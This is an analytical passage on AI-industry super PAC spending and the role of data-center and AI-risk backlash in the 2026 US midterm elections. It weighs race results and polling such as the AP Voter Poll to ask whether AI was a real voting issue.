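After the primaries the committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future could have spent more, since Bot Mutiny reports that its network still had $34 million in cash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centers and of systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all." Another possible reason is that winning a future legislator's goodwill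 costs less in a safe seat.

Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. This race best supports the idea that AI is a voting issue, although the nickname referred to data centers rather than the threat of rogue AI.

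Candidates who took extreme risks seriously could also win. El-Sayed won in Michigan while backing proposals like the superintelligence ban, though his victory does not show that this position helped him. No one appears to have counted how many campaign ads mentioned extinction or the Terminator, so it is unclear how common such appeals were.

### What the Democratic victory says about AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, which Curi (2026) had called the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping them win. Voters rejected data center projects in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organized, so this result may exaggerate national opposition.

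Opposition to a data center is also weak evidence that a voter fears for human survival or supports a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the backlash to higher utility bills and noise. Concerns about data centers and about human survival can reinforce each other, and Trump treated them as one when he complained of a "conspiracy against AI and Data Centers."

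The industry's losses are just as hard to interpret. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side that crypto and AI committees backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, but that count combines two industries. Stan adds that in the closest races most Republicans lost whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or from Public First. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better, so the results look more like a bad year for Republicans.

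Broader polling supports the same conclusion. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), about 4 in 10 called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Most were concerned about gas and grocery prices (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026). Most voters also seemed exhausted by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). These factors would explain a national swing without AI, on which neither party had an advantage five weeks earlier.

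Younger voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024, and Gallup found that young adults had turned against AI more sharply than any other age group. Concern about AI may have contributed to the shift in votes, but so may the prices of gas and groceries. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know whether young people who worried about AI changed their votes more than those who did not, or whether Republicans lost more ground in places with planned data centers than in similar places without them.

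Some members of Congress drew a stronger lesson from the result than these polls support. The day after the election, Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda.
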